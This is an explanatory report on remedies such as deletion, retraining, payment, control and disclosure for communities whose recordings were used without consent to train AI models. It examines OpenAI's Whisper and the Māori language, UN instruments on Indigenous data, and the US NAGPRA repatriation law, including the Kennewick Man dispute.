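# Remedies for communities whose material was used to train AI models without consent

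## What happens to data in training, and what a remedy can act on

AI developers need very large collections of text, sound and images, and they take much of this material from the open web. Some of it, such as recordings of elders, hymns, photographs of ceremonies and genetic sequences, comes from communities that never agreed to the use, many of them Indigenous peoples. An established remedy for taking objects and records without permission is repatriation, which means returning them to the people they came from. Museums and universities have returned human remains, carvings, sound recordings and blood samples, often after long disputes over ownership.

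That remedy is awkward to apply to a trained model. The community usually still has its recordings, since copying a file leaves the original in place, while the developer has a model that the recordings helped to make. How much a remedy can achieve depends on where in the process it acts.

### From the archive to the model

In an invented case, a coastal people of about 3,000 keeps an archive of 400 hours of recordings of stories, songs, quarrels over fishing grounds, and some chants that by custom only certain families may hear. Volunteers put 120 of those hours online to help learners who live abroad. Sixty elders speak in these recordings, for about two hours each. The volunteers also upload a few of the restricted chants by mistake.

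A scraper, a program that visits web pages and saves what it finds, copies the 120 hours of recordings. A company now also has a copy, and other people probably do too, because those who assemble web collections share them. An engineer then cuts the recordings into 14,400 clips of 30 seconds, pairs each with a transcript, and mixes them into a training set, the collection from which a model learns. The set holds 100,000 hours, so the archive makes up 0.12% of it. The archive's notes on who is speaking and who may listen are rarely kept with the clips.

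During training, software feeds the clips to the model in small batches. The model transcribes each clip, and the software measures the error and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce it. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the model produces. After training, the developer can delete the training set and the model will still transcribe speech, or generate it if it is a voice generator, just as well. Other developers may train the model further or train a new model on its outputs.

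The five stages leave different things for a remedy to act on:

| Stage | What still exists | Delete | Return | Control | Pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | The original 400 hours | Nothing; the community wants to keep them | Nothing, unless a university or broadcaster holds the masters | Access rules for later use | Licences for later use |
| Scraped copies | Files on the company's disks and elsewhere | Every copy the community can trace | The files, with a list of who received them | Terms on sharing | Past copying |
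| Training set | 14,400 clips with transcripts | The clips, before the next training run | Clips and transcripts | A veto over the next run | Use, by the hour of sound |
| Weights | One file of numbers, and any downloaded copies | The whole model; the archive's part alone only by retraining or by imperfect "unlearning" | A copy of the whole model | Licence conditions, a say over releases | A share of income |
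| Outputs and later models | Transcripts, synthetic voices, models built on the first | Stored outputs; each later model separately | Useful outputs, such as transcripts of the whole archive | Filters, corrections, limits on use | Royalties |

The remedies in the last two rows are much weaker for models with open weights, which the developer publishes for anyone to download. The developer can stop distributing the file but cannot recall existing copies, and licence conditions on those copies are effective only if someone is willing to enforce them abroad.

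### Memorised items and diffuse influence

The archive can leave two kinds of trace in the weights. One is memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce a training item exactly or almost exactly. Repetition makes memorisation more likely. If one of the restricted chants was on nine websites and the training set included all nine copies, a voice generator might reproduce it almost note for note. A speech recogniser outputs only text, so it cannot reproduce the sound, but it might insert a line of the chant into a transcript where nobody spoke it.

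Even so, no section of the weights file contains the chant. The weights that produce it also help produce many other outputs, and removing them would damage those outputs. The developer could have the model output the chant and give the community the result, but the community already has the chant, and the model could still produce it.

The other trace is diffuse influence, the difference between the model as it is and the model that the same training would have produced without the archive. It shows up as skills, such as telling a long vowel from a short one, guessing place names better, or producing synthetic speech with the elders' accent, without any single output copying a recording.

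The arithmetic of training explains why nobody can simply subtract this influence. At each step the software updates the weights by the rule

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, $g_t$ for the direction in which the error on the current batch grows fastest, and $\eta$ for a small step size. The direction $g_t$ depends on the current weights, and those depend on every earlier batch. A clip that enters at step 500 therefore changes the correction that every later clip causes. If a developer had logged each adjustment due to the archive and subtracted them all, the result would still differ from a model that had never met the archive, because all the other clips would have pushed the weights along another path. The sure way to find that other model is to train again without the archive. Training also involves chance (the starting numbers, the order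 of the clips), so two runs on identical data end with different weights, and the comparison only makes sense as an average.

The two traces call for different remedies. A filter on outputs can block a memorised chant if someone knows to look for it, but there is no obvious way to filter out an accent. Payment and control over use suit diffuse influence better, since neither requires anyone to isolate it. But payment requires someone to choose a share, and that choice is open to argument. The archive supplied 0.12% of the training set by hours, but all of the model's ability in its language if it was the only source in that language.

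### Proof, standing and partial return

Every claim of this kind, whether for a carving or a sound clip, raises the questions of what counts as proof that the item came from the community, who may bring the claim, and what the community gets instead when full return is impossible.

Proof depends on provenance, the documented origin and chain of custody of an object or a piece of data. The coastal people can easily show that the recordings are theirs. Showing that a particular model was trained on them is much harder if the developer publishes no list of its training data. Server logs might show the scraper's visits, which proves copying but not training. If the model reproduces a chant, that is stronger evidence of training, but only for that chant.

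Copyright in a recording often belongs to whoever made it, which for older archives tends to be a visiting linguist or a radio station. The speakers' heirs, the archive's trustees and the community's elected council each have some case for being the proper claimant, but a court may find that none of them has standing, the right to bring a claim.

Partial return means any settlement that gives back less than everything taken. It may provide a copy, legal title, control over use, or money. Almost every realistic remedy for a trained model is a partial return.

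### Why a collective claim is more than the sum of its members' claims

If one of the sixty elders objects, and the developer removes her two hours of recordings and retrains, the new model will behave almost exactly like the old one, because the other 59 elders use the same vowels and mostly the same words. The same is true for each elder, so sixty separate claims could each succeed and each change almost nothing. Removing all 120 hours at once would probably leave the model unable to use the language, so the community's largest contribution can be measured only by considering the recordings together.

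The old chants belong to the community as a whole. Nobody alive composed them, and no single member can license them or waive the rule about who may hear them. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus told a UN meeting in July 2026 that clicking a box on an online form does not amount to consent, because knowledge is collective and decisions about its use belong to customary law and collective procedures (*EMRIP19*, 2026). Carroll, Duarte and Liboiron (2024), in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, describe Indigenous peoples' wider claim to govern data about them or from them as a matter of relationships and responsibilities rather than transactions, and add that no single approach fits every people.

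A collective decision can override a granddaughter who wants her grandmother's voice in a language app, and rival bodies may each claim to speak for the same people. Much also depends on whether the state recognises the people. Mexico's delegate told the July 2026 meeting that a 2024 constitutional reform recognises Indigenous peoples as rights holders with legal personality, which should help with standing in Mexican courts. Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian at McGill University, told the same meeting that the United States does not recognise her community.

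### The UN Declaration and the 2025 study on data

The main international standard is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2007. Under Article 31, Indigenous peoples have the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions and genetic resources, and their intellectual property over them. Under Article 11, states must provide redress "through effective mechanisms, which may include restitution" for cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property taken without free, prior and informed consent. Consent meets this standard when a people gives it without pressure, beforehand and with knowledge of the effects.

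The words "may include" allow remedies other than returning what was taken, and claims about trained models depend on such remedies. However, the duty falls on states, not on the companies that train models. A claimant also has to argue that copying a file counts as taking property, which the reference to intellectual property supports but does not settle.

The Declaration is not a treaty, and a people cannot enforce it directly against a developer. Lawyers disagree about how much of it restates customary international law, which binds states regardless of treaties. The Declaration gains force mainly through national legislation. The Implementation Project (2026), which supports US tribal nations at the UN, points to Canada's 2021 law, which requires the government to bring federal laws into line with the Declaration. States have drafted a treaty on a related problem, the World Intellectual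 Property Organization's 2024 treaty on genetic resources and traditional knowledge. It would require patent applicants to disclose where such material came from, but so far has no rule on sharing benefits. By July 2026, 44 countries had signed it and four had ratified it, but it needs 15 ratifications to enter into force.

In *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples applied the Declaration's principles to data. The Mechanism's seven independent experts advise the UN Human Rights Council. They issued a draft in May 2025 and the final version that August. In the draft, they define Indigenous data as information in any format, including language, that is about, from or may affect Indigenous peoples, so the coastal archive qualifies. They count "data repatriation" as part of data governance, alongside access, reuse and consent,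 and they treat individual and collective consent separately. They also write that Indigenous sovereignty must extend to "algorithmic models and artificial intelligence systems".

That last statement is the boldest and has the least support. The experts attribute the paragraph to a submission from one non-governmental organisation, IT for Change. They do not explain what sovereignty over a model would mean when hundreds of communities, and millions of other people, supplied its training set. They also leave the statement out of the formal advice annexed to the draft. In that advice, they ask states and companies to recognise Indigenous sovereignty over data and to implement Indigenous data governance, including repatriation, when AI systems use the data. They also ask states and international organisations to hold AI producers accountable for violating intellectual property rights. They propose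 no measure for models already trained. This may be partly because their list of the articles that support a right to data includes Article 31 but omits Article 11, which covers redress.

The study is advisory, and governments have treated it that way. *Human rights and Indigenous Peoples* (2025), a draft UN Human Rights Council resolution from October 2025, takes note of the study and encourages governments to "consider implementing" its advice. It also encourages states and companies to create spaces for Indigenous peoples to take part in AI development. *Indigenous data sovereignty* (Kukutai, 2023) found few tangible examples of regulation that lets Indigenous peoples directly control and benefit from their information, and neither the study nor the draft resolution would compel a developer to change that.

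### What speakers asked for in July 2026

The Expert Mechanism returned to the subject in July 2026 with a panel on AI at its Geneva session. The United Nations' speech-recognition transcript garbles some names but conveys the substance. Speakers repeatedly complained about training. A speaker for the Kimberley Aboriginal Women's Council, from Australia, said that AI systems were copying sacred symbols and artistic styles and depriving communities of the income. A young Tsimane delegate from Bolivia said that models were feeding on Indigenous cultures and languages, and profiting from them, without consent.

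Most of the requests concerned the future: consent before collection, a role in design, money for Indigenous-led systems, guidance from the Expert Mechanism. A handful concerned harm already done:

- The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions asked for accessible ways to challenge decisions and obtain remedies that are "effective and culturally appropriate".
- Australia's representative supported "clearer redress where harm occurs".
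- Vasily Nemechkin, a legal scholar at Mordovia State University in Russia, called for an international complaints mechanism for rights violations involving AI.
- Action for Human Rights, an advocacy group, wanted legal recognition of collective data rights, with benefit-sharing arrangements that could include contractual royalties.
- Hmong Heritage asked for help in getting AI systems to correct false accounts of its people.

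Of these, only royalties and corrections correspond to a definite entry in the table of stages. Nobody asked a developer to delete or retrain a model, or to remove a community's material from one. A technology founder, introduced as Owens, came closest by saying that a model trained on an Indigenous language "must answer to that language's people", but did not explain how.

This is weak evidence about what communities want. Speakers from the floor had very little time, and the chair cut several off, including the Tsimane delegate just after his complaint. Much of the remaining discussion was about data centres, and Mongabay's *Indigenous advocates push for rights protections around AI data centers* (2026) is mostly about the advocates' demands on land and water. Still, the experts left the meeting with no proposal about existing models to pass on to the Human Rights Council.

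Anne Dennis of the New South Wales Aboriginal Land Council pointed out that Australia, which had just spoken in favour of redress, endorsed the Declaration in 2009 but has never incorporated it into domestic law. Annexa Cunningham, a member of the Expert Mechanism, asked the panellists how to turn general principles into concrete accountability mechanisms. Nemechkin answered that UN Indigenous bodies should start work on an international document modelled on the global action plan for Indigenous languages. That plan is not binding on states. Arista agreed with Nemechkin and asked for a standing working group.

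## OpenAI's Whisper and the Māori language

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a model that transcribes speech in dozens of languages and translates it into English. OpenAI had trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. About 0.2% of that, 1,381 hours, was labeled as Māori, the language of New Zealand's Indigenous people (te reo Māori, or te reo). Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station in the far north of the country, had been building its own Māori speech tools from recordings that people had agreed to give. Its staff objected that OpenAI had used the language without consent.

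Most communities can only suspect that a model was trained on their material. OpenAI published how many hours of Māori audio it used to train Whisper, and the argument is about what that disclosure entitles anyone to.

### What OpenAI disclosed

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2022), the paper by Whisper's developers, describes the source of the training data in a single sentence, as audio on the internet that comes with transcripts. It names no website, broadcaster or archive as a source and does not discuss permission. Its acknowledgements thank "the millions of people who were involved in creating the data". The developers released the models but not the audio.

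OpenAI's developers filtered Whisper's training data by language. One program guessed the language of each recording from its sound, and another identified the language of the transcript. If the two matched, the pair became a transcription example. If they differed, the developers kept the pair only when the transcript was in English, and used it as a translation example. The Whisper paper lists all 1,381 hours of Māori under translation and none under transcription. So OpenAI seems to have collected speech that a program classified as Māori, paired with English text. The recordings could have come from subtitled television, but nobody outside OpenAI knows.

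The program labelled about 9,000 hours of translation data as Welsh, more than it labelled as French or Spanish, but the developers found that most of it was English speech with English captions. They report no such check for Māori. Whisper's translations from Māori are certainly worse than the 1,381 hours labelled as Māori would suggest. The large-v2 model scored 10.2 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, against 27.3 for Malay, which had 1,691 hours. Mislabelled English could explain some of that gap, as could the help that Malay gets from its close relative Indonesian. The true amount of Māori speech may be well below 1,381 hours, and the figure gives no information about any particular recording.

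### The Papa Reo objections

Papa Reo is Te Hiku's language technology project, which the New Zealand government has funded since 2020. In early 2023, four of its staff wrote in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023) that critics were focused on image generators that imitated artists, while hardly anyone had commented on Whisper. Their main questions, quoted in *8th February 2023* (Willison, 2023), were where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make a derived work and then open-source it.

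A good answer to one of these questions would not settle the others. A broadcaster that puts an interview online has given the public access to it, but has not thereby licensed it as training material. A speaker who licensed her own interview would still have no authority to let a company publish a tool for the whole language. Open-sourcing is the most serious of the three because OpenAI cannot reverse it.

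The project's engineers also fine-tuned Whisper for Māori and New Zealand English, training the released weights further on their own recordings. According to Best of AI's *openais whisper is another case study in colonisation*, a summary of the post, the word error rate (roughly, the share of words the model gets wrong) fell significantly. The released models had made many errors in Māori. In OpenAI's own tests on FLEURS, a collection of read sentences in about 100 languages, the original large model had a word error rate of 45.7% for Māori and large-v2 had 38.5%, against 4.2% for English. The smallest model's rate for Māori was 94.5%.

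Although the experiment had worked, the team would not use the fine-tuned model in production. The summary gives ethical implications and potential harm to Indigenous languages as the reasons. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, a later paper by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues on their own speech recogniser, says that data sovereignty compels them to use data collected with proper permission. Fine-tuning does not meet that requirement, because the new weights start from the old ones and keep whatever came from the scraped recordings.

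### The case for including small languages

OpenAI's developers have a reasonable argument for including Māori in Whisper's training data. They found that the amount of training data for a language strongly predicts accuracy, with the error rate halving for every 16-fold increase. Most languages had under 1,000 hours, and the developers called for a targeted effort to collect more. If developers leave small languages out, speakers get tools that work only in English. Māori is at risk of this because it has about 71,000 highly proficient speakers, too few to attract much commercial investment.

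Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, that generative AI can "absolutely assist" in reviving Indigenous languages. But he was concerned about a non-Māori organisation rolling out the model. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, told Chandran that data is like land and natural resources, and that such systems could teach false histories.

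General models have also improved a great deal. In *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription*, the voice AI company ElevenLabs reports a 3.1% error rate for its Scribe model on the Māori part of FLEURS. That is the best evidence for the inclusive approach, though FLEURS is a poor test of Māori. Duncan and colleagues found that its sentences are translations from Wikipedia with beginners' grammar mistakes, and that only four people appear to read them, two with poor pronunciation. Whisper still performs poorly on multilingual recordings. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) tested it on interviews that included English, Cantonese, Taishanese and Māori, and found its output useful as a first draft only for the English segments.

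I think the inclusion argument shows that Māori speakers could benefit from a model that works in their language, but not that OpenAI had to train it without asking.

OpenAI has said very little. It did not respond to Chandran's request for comment, and pointed only to a general website statement about working with industry leaders and policymakers. Its model card, available on Mintlify, advises users against "transcribing recordings without consent".

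### Which remedies would work

The most concrete request came from outside New Zealand's institutions. In a thread titled *Māori language governance & removal* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the user mmitchell proposed working with Māori on how their data may be used, then retraining and re-releasing every version of Whisper without the language. Sanchit Gandhi, an engineer at Hugging Face, replied that the site had no access to the training set and that only OpenAI could retrain the model.

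If OpenAI deleted the 1,381 hours of audio labeled as Māori, that audio would stay out of future models, but existing copies of Whisper would not change. A filter that relied on the label would also miss any Māori speech that the program had labeled as another language.

Retraining Whisper without its Māori data is more feasible than it sounds. The developers trained medium-sized models on fractions of their data, and the English error rate was 10.9% with 8% of the data, compared with 9.9% with all of it. Removing the 0.2% that is Māori should make no visible difference to English or most other languages. Māori speakers would lose a speech recogniser, though a weak one. But the retrained model would not replace the old one, whose published weights cannot be recalled.

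Gandhi suggested a simpler measure. Before transcribing, Whisper outputs a marker for the language it has detected, and a user can set the probability of the Māori marker to zero so that the model never chooses Māori. This setting is on the user's own machine, so it restricts only people who choose to apply it, and it removes nothing that the model learned. It also penalises Māori speakers, who would get a transcript in some other language if they used a blocked copy.

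It is unclear what a payment would be based on, since OpenAI gives Whisper's weights away, although it also sells transcription as a service. One could argue for 0.2% of that income, based on Māori's share of all the training audio, or 1.1%, based on its share of the translation data alone. It is also unclear who would receive the money. Michael Running Wolf, who founded the non-profit Indigenous in AI, told Chandran that companies have no legal obligation to compensate communities for their data, and suggested a data cooperative that could collect payments. Te Hiku does not seem to want this kind of money. Jones said it had turned down several companies that wanted to commercialise its data.

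A share in control would come closer to what the objectors ask for. Jones complained that no proficient Māori speakers help create the big companies' tools (Scoop, 2024). OpenAI could give such speakers a say over its next speech model, including the right to block its release, but not over the weights it has already published.

Disclosure is the remedy that faces no technical obstacle. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku wrote in the Hugging Face thread that his side was not asking for access to the data, but wanted to know which recordings OpenAI had used, where they came from and how it obtained them. OpenAI could publish a list of sources without changing the model, and individual broadcasters and speakers could use the list to find out whether they have a claim.

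### Who could sue

Copyright protects individual recordings, not the language spoken in them. It usually belongs to whoever made the recording, so an elder who speaks on it may have no claim. Te Hiku could sue over its own broadcasts, but it would have to show that OpenAI copied them. Without a list of sources, it would have to rely on statistical tests of the model or a court order for disclosure. A win would cover only those broadcasts, not the rest of the 1,381 hours.

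No organisation clearly has the authority to bring a claim for all Māori. Te Hiku belongs to five *iwi* (tribes) of the Far North, so it has authority there but not over other iwi. The Waitangi Tribunal hears Māori claims under the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, but only against the Crown, and the duties in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples fall on states. A collective claim would therefore have to go through the New Zealand government, as a demand for new law.

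Māori also disagree about who has been exploiting the language. On his blog, Taiuru wrote that Māori are perhaps the biggest culprits in commercialising it, citing an online dictionary that charges its users and people who coined Māori terms for Android phones without sharing them. He added that nobody speaks out until a Māori-owned business is directly threatened. This disagreement makes it harder for any single organisation, including Te Hiku, to represent the language in court, though it does not excuse a foreign company that asked nobody for permission.

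### What Te Hiku built instead

Te Hiku has been on air since 1990 and by 2017 had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. Transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive, so the station decided to train a speech recogniser. It asked the public to read phrases aloud, and more than 2,500 people supplied over 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days, according to Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*.

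Contributors gave their voices under the kaitiakitanga licence. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, so Te Hiku holds the recordings as a guardian and not as property to sell. The licence's central term is that people may use the data only for the benefit of Māori. Te Hiku does not use an ordinary open licence because it would let anyone reuse the material for nearly any purpose.

The licence binds only people who accept it, so it doesn't bind scrapers. The term "benefit" is also open to interpretation, and a company offering free Māori transcription could say that it qualifies. In practice the licence works because Te Hiku decides who gets the data. Te Hiku can also offer its models as an online service that it can switch off. In 2024 the public broadcaster RNZ was planning to build this service into its own work.

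For older recordings Te Hiku had to negotiate. RNZ signed an agreement with it in December 2023, and the national audiovisual archive, Ngā Taonga, then consulted Māori in an online meeting and in conversations with individuals and iwi. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists the conditions that came out of it:

- Nobody makes money from access to the recordings.
- The archive supplies only material that has already been on air and carries no restrictions.
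- Nobody rebroadcasts or reuses the recordings beyond what the parties agreed.
- The parties review the tools for their handling of dialect and of names no longer in use.

RNZ had never before opened its archive for training AI tools. The talks took months, although the public had already heard the recordings and a scraper can copy such material in seconds.

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that Te Hiku's training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours while the error rate fell from 27% to 10%. These error rates come from the station's own test set, so they are not comparable with Whisper's scores on FLEURS. Te Hiku's current model has 120 million parameters, compared with 1,550 million for the largest Whisper model.

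They also describe how this control works day to day. One new version of the model had a lower error rate but no longer handled a regional accent well. Northern speakers often pronounce *whakarongo* (to listen) as "hakarongo", and the model had begun to spell such words as they sounded, sometimes splitting them into nonsense. The language specialists refused to release it despite its lower error rate. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English audio had caused the problem, so it rebalanced the data with about 90 hours of regional Māori speech and over 500 hours of synthetic mixed-language speech before releasing the model.

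Smaller projects can work too. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice that the researchers Keegan and Eng built from under eight hours of good recordings. The voice runs offline and has a word error rate of 6.78%.

### Māori responses in 2026

By 2026, the complaint had spread from speech to music. In June, New Zealanders learned that AI companies had used well-known local songs without permission. The singer Dame Hinewehi Mohi said this exposed cultural and creative theft (Husband, 2026, *Dame Hinewehi Mohi*). The same week, Māori experts warned of a new form of digital colonisation (Husband, 2026, *Digital Colonisation 2.0*).

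Officials and politicians responded with proposals. In July the Privacy Commissioner argued that privacy protection must be accompanied by recognition of Māori perspectives on data (Tukaki, 2026, *Privacy Commissioner Urges Māori Voice in the Future of Data*). New Zealand's privacy law protects identifiable individuals, so it does little to protect a language. In September the Labour Party promised an Office of AI and protections for artists and creators if it won the 2026 election (Tukaki, 2026, *AI on Our Terms*). Others continued to develop AI, including a partnership announced in August that aims to base it on *tikanga*, Māori customary practice (Tukaki, 2026, *Māori-Led AI*).

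In late November the technologist Amber Craig told Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, that companies would monetise Māori data and sell it back to Māori. People at Papawai Marae, a community meeting place in the Wairarapa region, are asking how to recover data that others have taken about their land and water, and how to host it on their own land. Because this data exists as files, its holders can still return it. Craig is holding a gathering at the marae from 11 to 13 December 2026 on the Doctrine of Discovery (the principle by which European powers claimed lands new to them), its impact on Māori data today, and what a future shaped by Māori knowledge could look like.

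## The US law on returning ancestors and sacred objects

President George Bush signed the Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act (NAGPRA) in November 1990. It requires American museums to list the Native American remains and certain objects in their collections, contact the peoples these probably came from, and return them on request unless the museum can prove that someone entitled to part with them did so. OpenAI, by contrast, did not have to disclose whose recordings it had used to train Whisper. NAGPRA covers bodies and objects but not data about them, so it is a better guide to disclosure and proof than to the treatment of copies.

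### Which institutions and items the law covers

NAGPRA applies to federal agencies and to any museum, university, or state or local government body that receives federal funds. The *Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Regulations* (eCFR, 2023) set out the detailed rules. A grant to one department makes the whole university subject to the law, but payment for goods sold to the government under a contract does not count as federal funds. The law does not cover private collectors or museums in US territories such as Puerto Rico.

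The Smithsonian Institution returns remains under a separate law. In January 2024, a Smithsonian task force recommended that the institution return or bury, by 2030, all the remains it had obtained without consent (McKeown 2025, *Repatriation Update*).

NAGPRA covers four kinds of item:

- Human remains are any physical part of the body of a Native American person.
- Funerary objects are things that people placed with or near the dead as part of a death rite.
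- Sacred objects are specific ceremonial objects that religious leaders need for present-day practice.
- Objects of cultural patrimony are so central to a group that no individual could sell them or give them away.

The definition of cultural patrimony allows a group to recover an object even if one of its own members sold it. The claim that no single member can license a people's old chants rests on the same idea.

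### From inventory to transfer

A museum has to decide where human remains came from before anyone asks for them. The same rule applies to funerary objects when the location of the related remains is known. For other items, the museum publishes a general description and waits for a claim.

| Stage | Human remains and associated funerary objects | Other funerary objects, sacred objects and cultural patrimony |
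|---|---|---|
| List | An itemised inventory, which the museum completes after consulting tribes | A summary of the collection, which the museum writes before consulting |
| Decision on origin | Before any claim | In response to a claim, within 90 days |
| Public notice | Before the museum acts on a claim | After the museum accepts a claim |
| What the claimant must show | Nothing more, if the notice names the claimant | That the object fits a definition, that it is connected to the claimant, and that there is reason to doubt the museum's right to it |
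| Legal transfer | Within 90 days of accepting the request | Between 30 and 90 days after the notice |

The museum must invite every tribe with a potential connection to consult, discuss who the remains belong to and how to care for them in the meantime, and record any disagreement. The notice then appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In April 2026, for example, the National Park Service (2026) published one for the Robert S. Peabody Institute of Archaeology, which had completed an inventory of human remains and determined their cultural affiliation. The museum cannot transfer anything until 30 days after the notice, which gives other claimants time to come forward.

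The museum completes the legal transfer by sending a written statement that gives up control. The museum and the tribe arrange the physical move separately. Some tribes prefer to leave their ancestors where they are until they have land for a burial or the season is right for a ceremony.

A museum can refuse to return an object if it proves a "right of possession", meaning it acquired the object with the voluntary consent of a person or group who had the authority to give it up. Consent obtained by threats or fraud does not count. For a voice recording, the equivalent question would be whether the person who uploaded it had the authority to do so.

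### How a museum establishes origin

Cultural affiliation is the link between an item and a present-day people, a reasonable connection "based on a relationship of shared group identity". To establish it, a museum must identify an earlier group connected to the item, a present-day tribe or Native Hawaiian organisation, and a relationship between the two that it can reasonably trace through time.

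The museum may rely on anthropological, archaeological, biological, folkloric, geographical, historical, kinship, linguistic or oral traditional information, or other relevant information and expert opinion. Native American traditional knowledge counts as expert opinion. No kind of evidence outranks another, and one kind is enough if no other is available. Gaps in the record are not a reason to refuse. By this standard, the language of a recording would probably be enough to connect the recording with a people, but not to show that a company had trained a model on it.

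The rules in force since January 2024 lowered the standard of proof, at least in wording. Museums used to need a "preponderance of the evidence" to find affiliation, meaning that it was more likely than not. They now need only a reasonable connection. The Department of the Interior's *Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act Systematic Processes* (2023), which sets out the new rules and answers public comments, calls the two standards similar but says that museums had misapplied the older one. Preponderance still applies to claimants not named in the notice and to disputes between rival claimants.

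The larger change was the end of the category "culturally unidentifiable". A museum could put remains in this category if it found no documented tribal connection, and most catalogued remains ended up there. According to Native News Online, museums then had no duty to look for a connection themselves. ProPublica found that institutions had dismissed tribes' oral histories as insufficient, declared remains unidentifiable, and allowed research on them over the tribes' objections. Rules from 2010 required museums to offer many of these remains to the tribes whose land they came from, but kept the category.

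Suppose a museum's only record of a skeleton is a card giving a county and the year 1931. Under the old rules, the museum could easily have called the skeleton unidentifiable. Now the county alone can be enough to identify the people who once lived there, the tribe that descends from them, and the relationship between the two. The museum may still conclude that it cannot identify an affiliated tribe, but it must explain in writing what information it considered. It may then transfer the remains to a tribe or rebury them, but it is not required to do either.

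### Who can claim

Lineal descendants have the first claim to human remains, funerary objects and sacred objects. They trace their ancestry to a known individual through either the common-law system of descent or their own kinship system. Cultural patrimony belongs to the group, so individual descendants have no priority in claiming it.

Native Hawaiian organisations and federally recognised tribes come after descendants in priority. Native Hawaiians therefore have standing under NAGPRA even though the United States does not recognise a Native Hawaiian government.

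Several peoples can make a joint request, which counts as a single claim. They can also share the work of reburial. For example, staff from the University of Minnesota and its art museum took Mimbres ancestral remains and belongings back to their homelands, where Hopi and Pueblo communities led the reburial.

If claims compete, the museum must choose the tribe with the closest affiliation. A clear connection in the evidence ranks first, followed by a connection based on both geography and acquisition history, then geography alone, then acquisition history alone. If the museum cannot decide, it keeps the items until the parties agree or an arbitrator or court decides. In Hawai'i, a family with a traceable link can outrank the Office of Hawaiian Affairs, a large state agency. The Department of the Interior adopted that order after consulting Native Hawaiians.

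The main groups without standing are Native communities that lack federal recognition, including tribes that only a state recognises. Of the 53 comments on this question, 40 favoured giving them standing. The Department of the Interior replied that the Act's definition did not allow it, citing a 2021 Supreme Court decision on a nearly identical definition in another law. A federal court in Vermont had ruled the other way in a 1992 case about an Abenaki group, but the Department pointed out that no other court had followed the ruling. An unrecognised group can still join a recognised tribe's request if the tribe agrees.

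The official list of tribes makes it quick to establish who may speak for a people, a question that remains open for Māori speech data. But the list is decided by the government, which took much of the land and many of the remains.

A tribe permanently loses its right to claim if it makes no request before the museum sends its transfer statement to someone else.

### The Ancient One

The best-known dispute under NAGPRA began in July 1996, when two students found a human skull in the Columbia River at Kennewick, Washington, on land that the US Army Corps of Engineers managed. The archaeologist James Chatters recovered most of the skeleton, which had a stone spear point embedded in the hip. The man lived about 8,500 years ago. Scientists named him Kennewick Man, and the region's tribes call him the Ancient One.

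The Umatilla, Yakama, Nez Perce and Colville tribes and the Wanapum, a band without federal recognition, asked to rebury the Ancient One. The Corps agreed, but eight anthropologists sued to stop the transfer so they could study him. In 2000 Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt decided, based on geography and oral tradition, that the Ancient One was culturally affiliated with the claimants.

The courts overturned that decision. NAGPRA defines "Native American" as relating to a tribe, people or culture "that is indigenous" to the United States. In 2004 a federal appeals court read the present tense to mean that, to qualify, remains must have a connection to a people who exist today. The court found no adequate evidence of such a connection and gave little weight to oral tradition about events so long ago. The skeleton was therefore not legally Native American, and NAGPRA did not apply. The scientists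 examined it in 2005 and 2006, and their leader, Douglas Owsley of the Smithsonian, argued from the shape of the skull that the man most resembled Polynesians and the Ainu of Japan.

In 2015 a team led by Eske Willerslev at the University of Copenhagen sequenced DNA from a hand bone and found that the man was more closely related to living Native Americans than to any other population. Members of the Colville tribes had provided DNA for comparison. The Corps accepted in 2016 that he was Native American, but the tribes would still have had to go through the claims procedure if Congress had not passed a law that December ordering the transfer. In February 2017 more than 200 tribal members buried him at a secret location.

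The study of his bones settled a question that the courts had answered wrongly, as supporters of research can point out. But Babbitt had reached the right conclusion about the man's descendants 15 years earlier, using kinds of evidence that NAGPRA expressly allows. The tribes waited 20 years mainly because a court demanded proof that is available for very few remains of that age. This delay is a good reason to accept reasonable evidence of origin rather than wait for conclusive evidence.

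In its 2023 rule, the Department of the Interior adopts a broader definition that includes any people or culture from before European contact and no longer requires museums to show continuity through time. Under that rule, the place where the students found the Ancient One would probably be enough. But regulations cannot change the words of the Act, and a court could still follow the 2004 decision. The Department's position has also been weaker since June 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

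### Data that stays after the remains go home

Even after the Ancient One's burial, scientists still have his genome sequence and the measurements and scans of his bones. NAGPRA gives the tribes no right to recover any of this data or to decide who uses it.

In *Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act Proposed Rule* (2023), the National Association of Tribal Historic Preservation Officers asked the Department of the Interior to count casts, replicas and digital data from a Native American person as human remains. Thirteen comments made similar requests, and some also proposed a ban on selling such data without the affiliated tribe's consent. The Department refused both changes because it considered them inconsistent with the Act.

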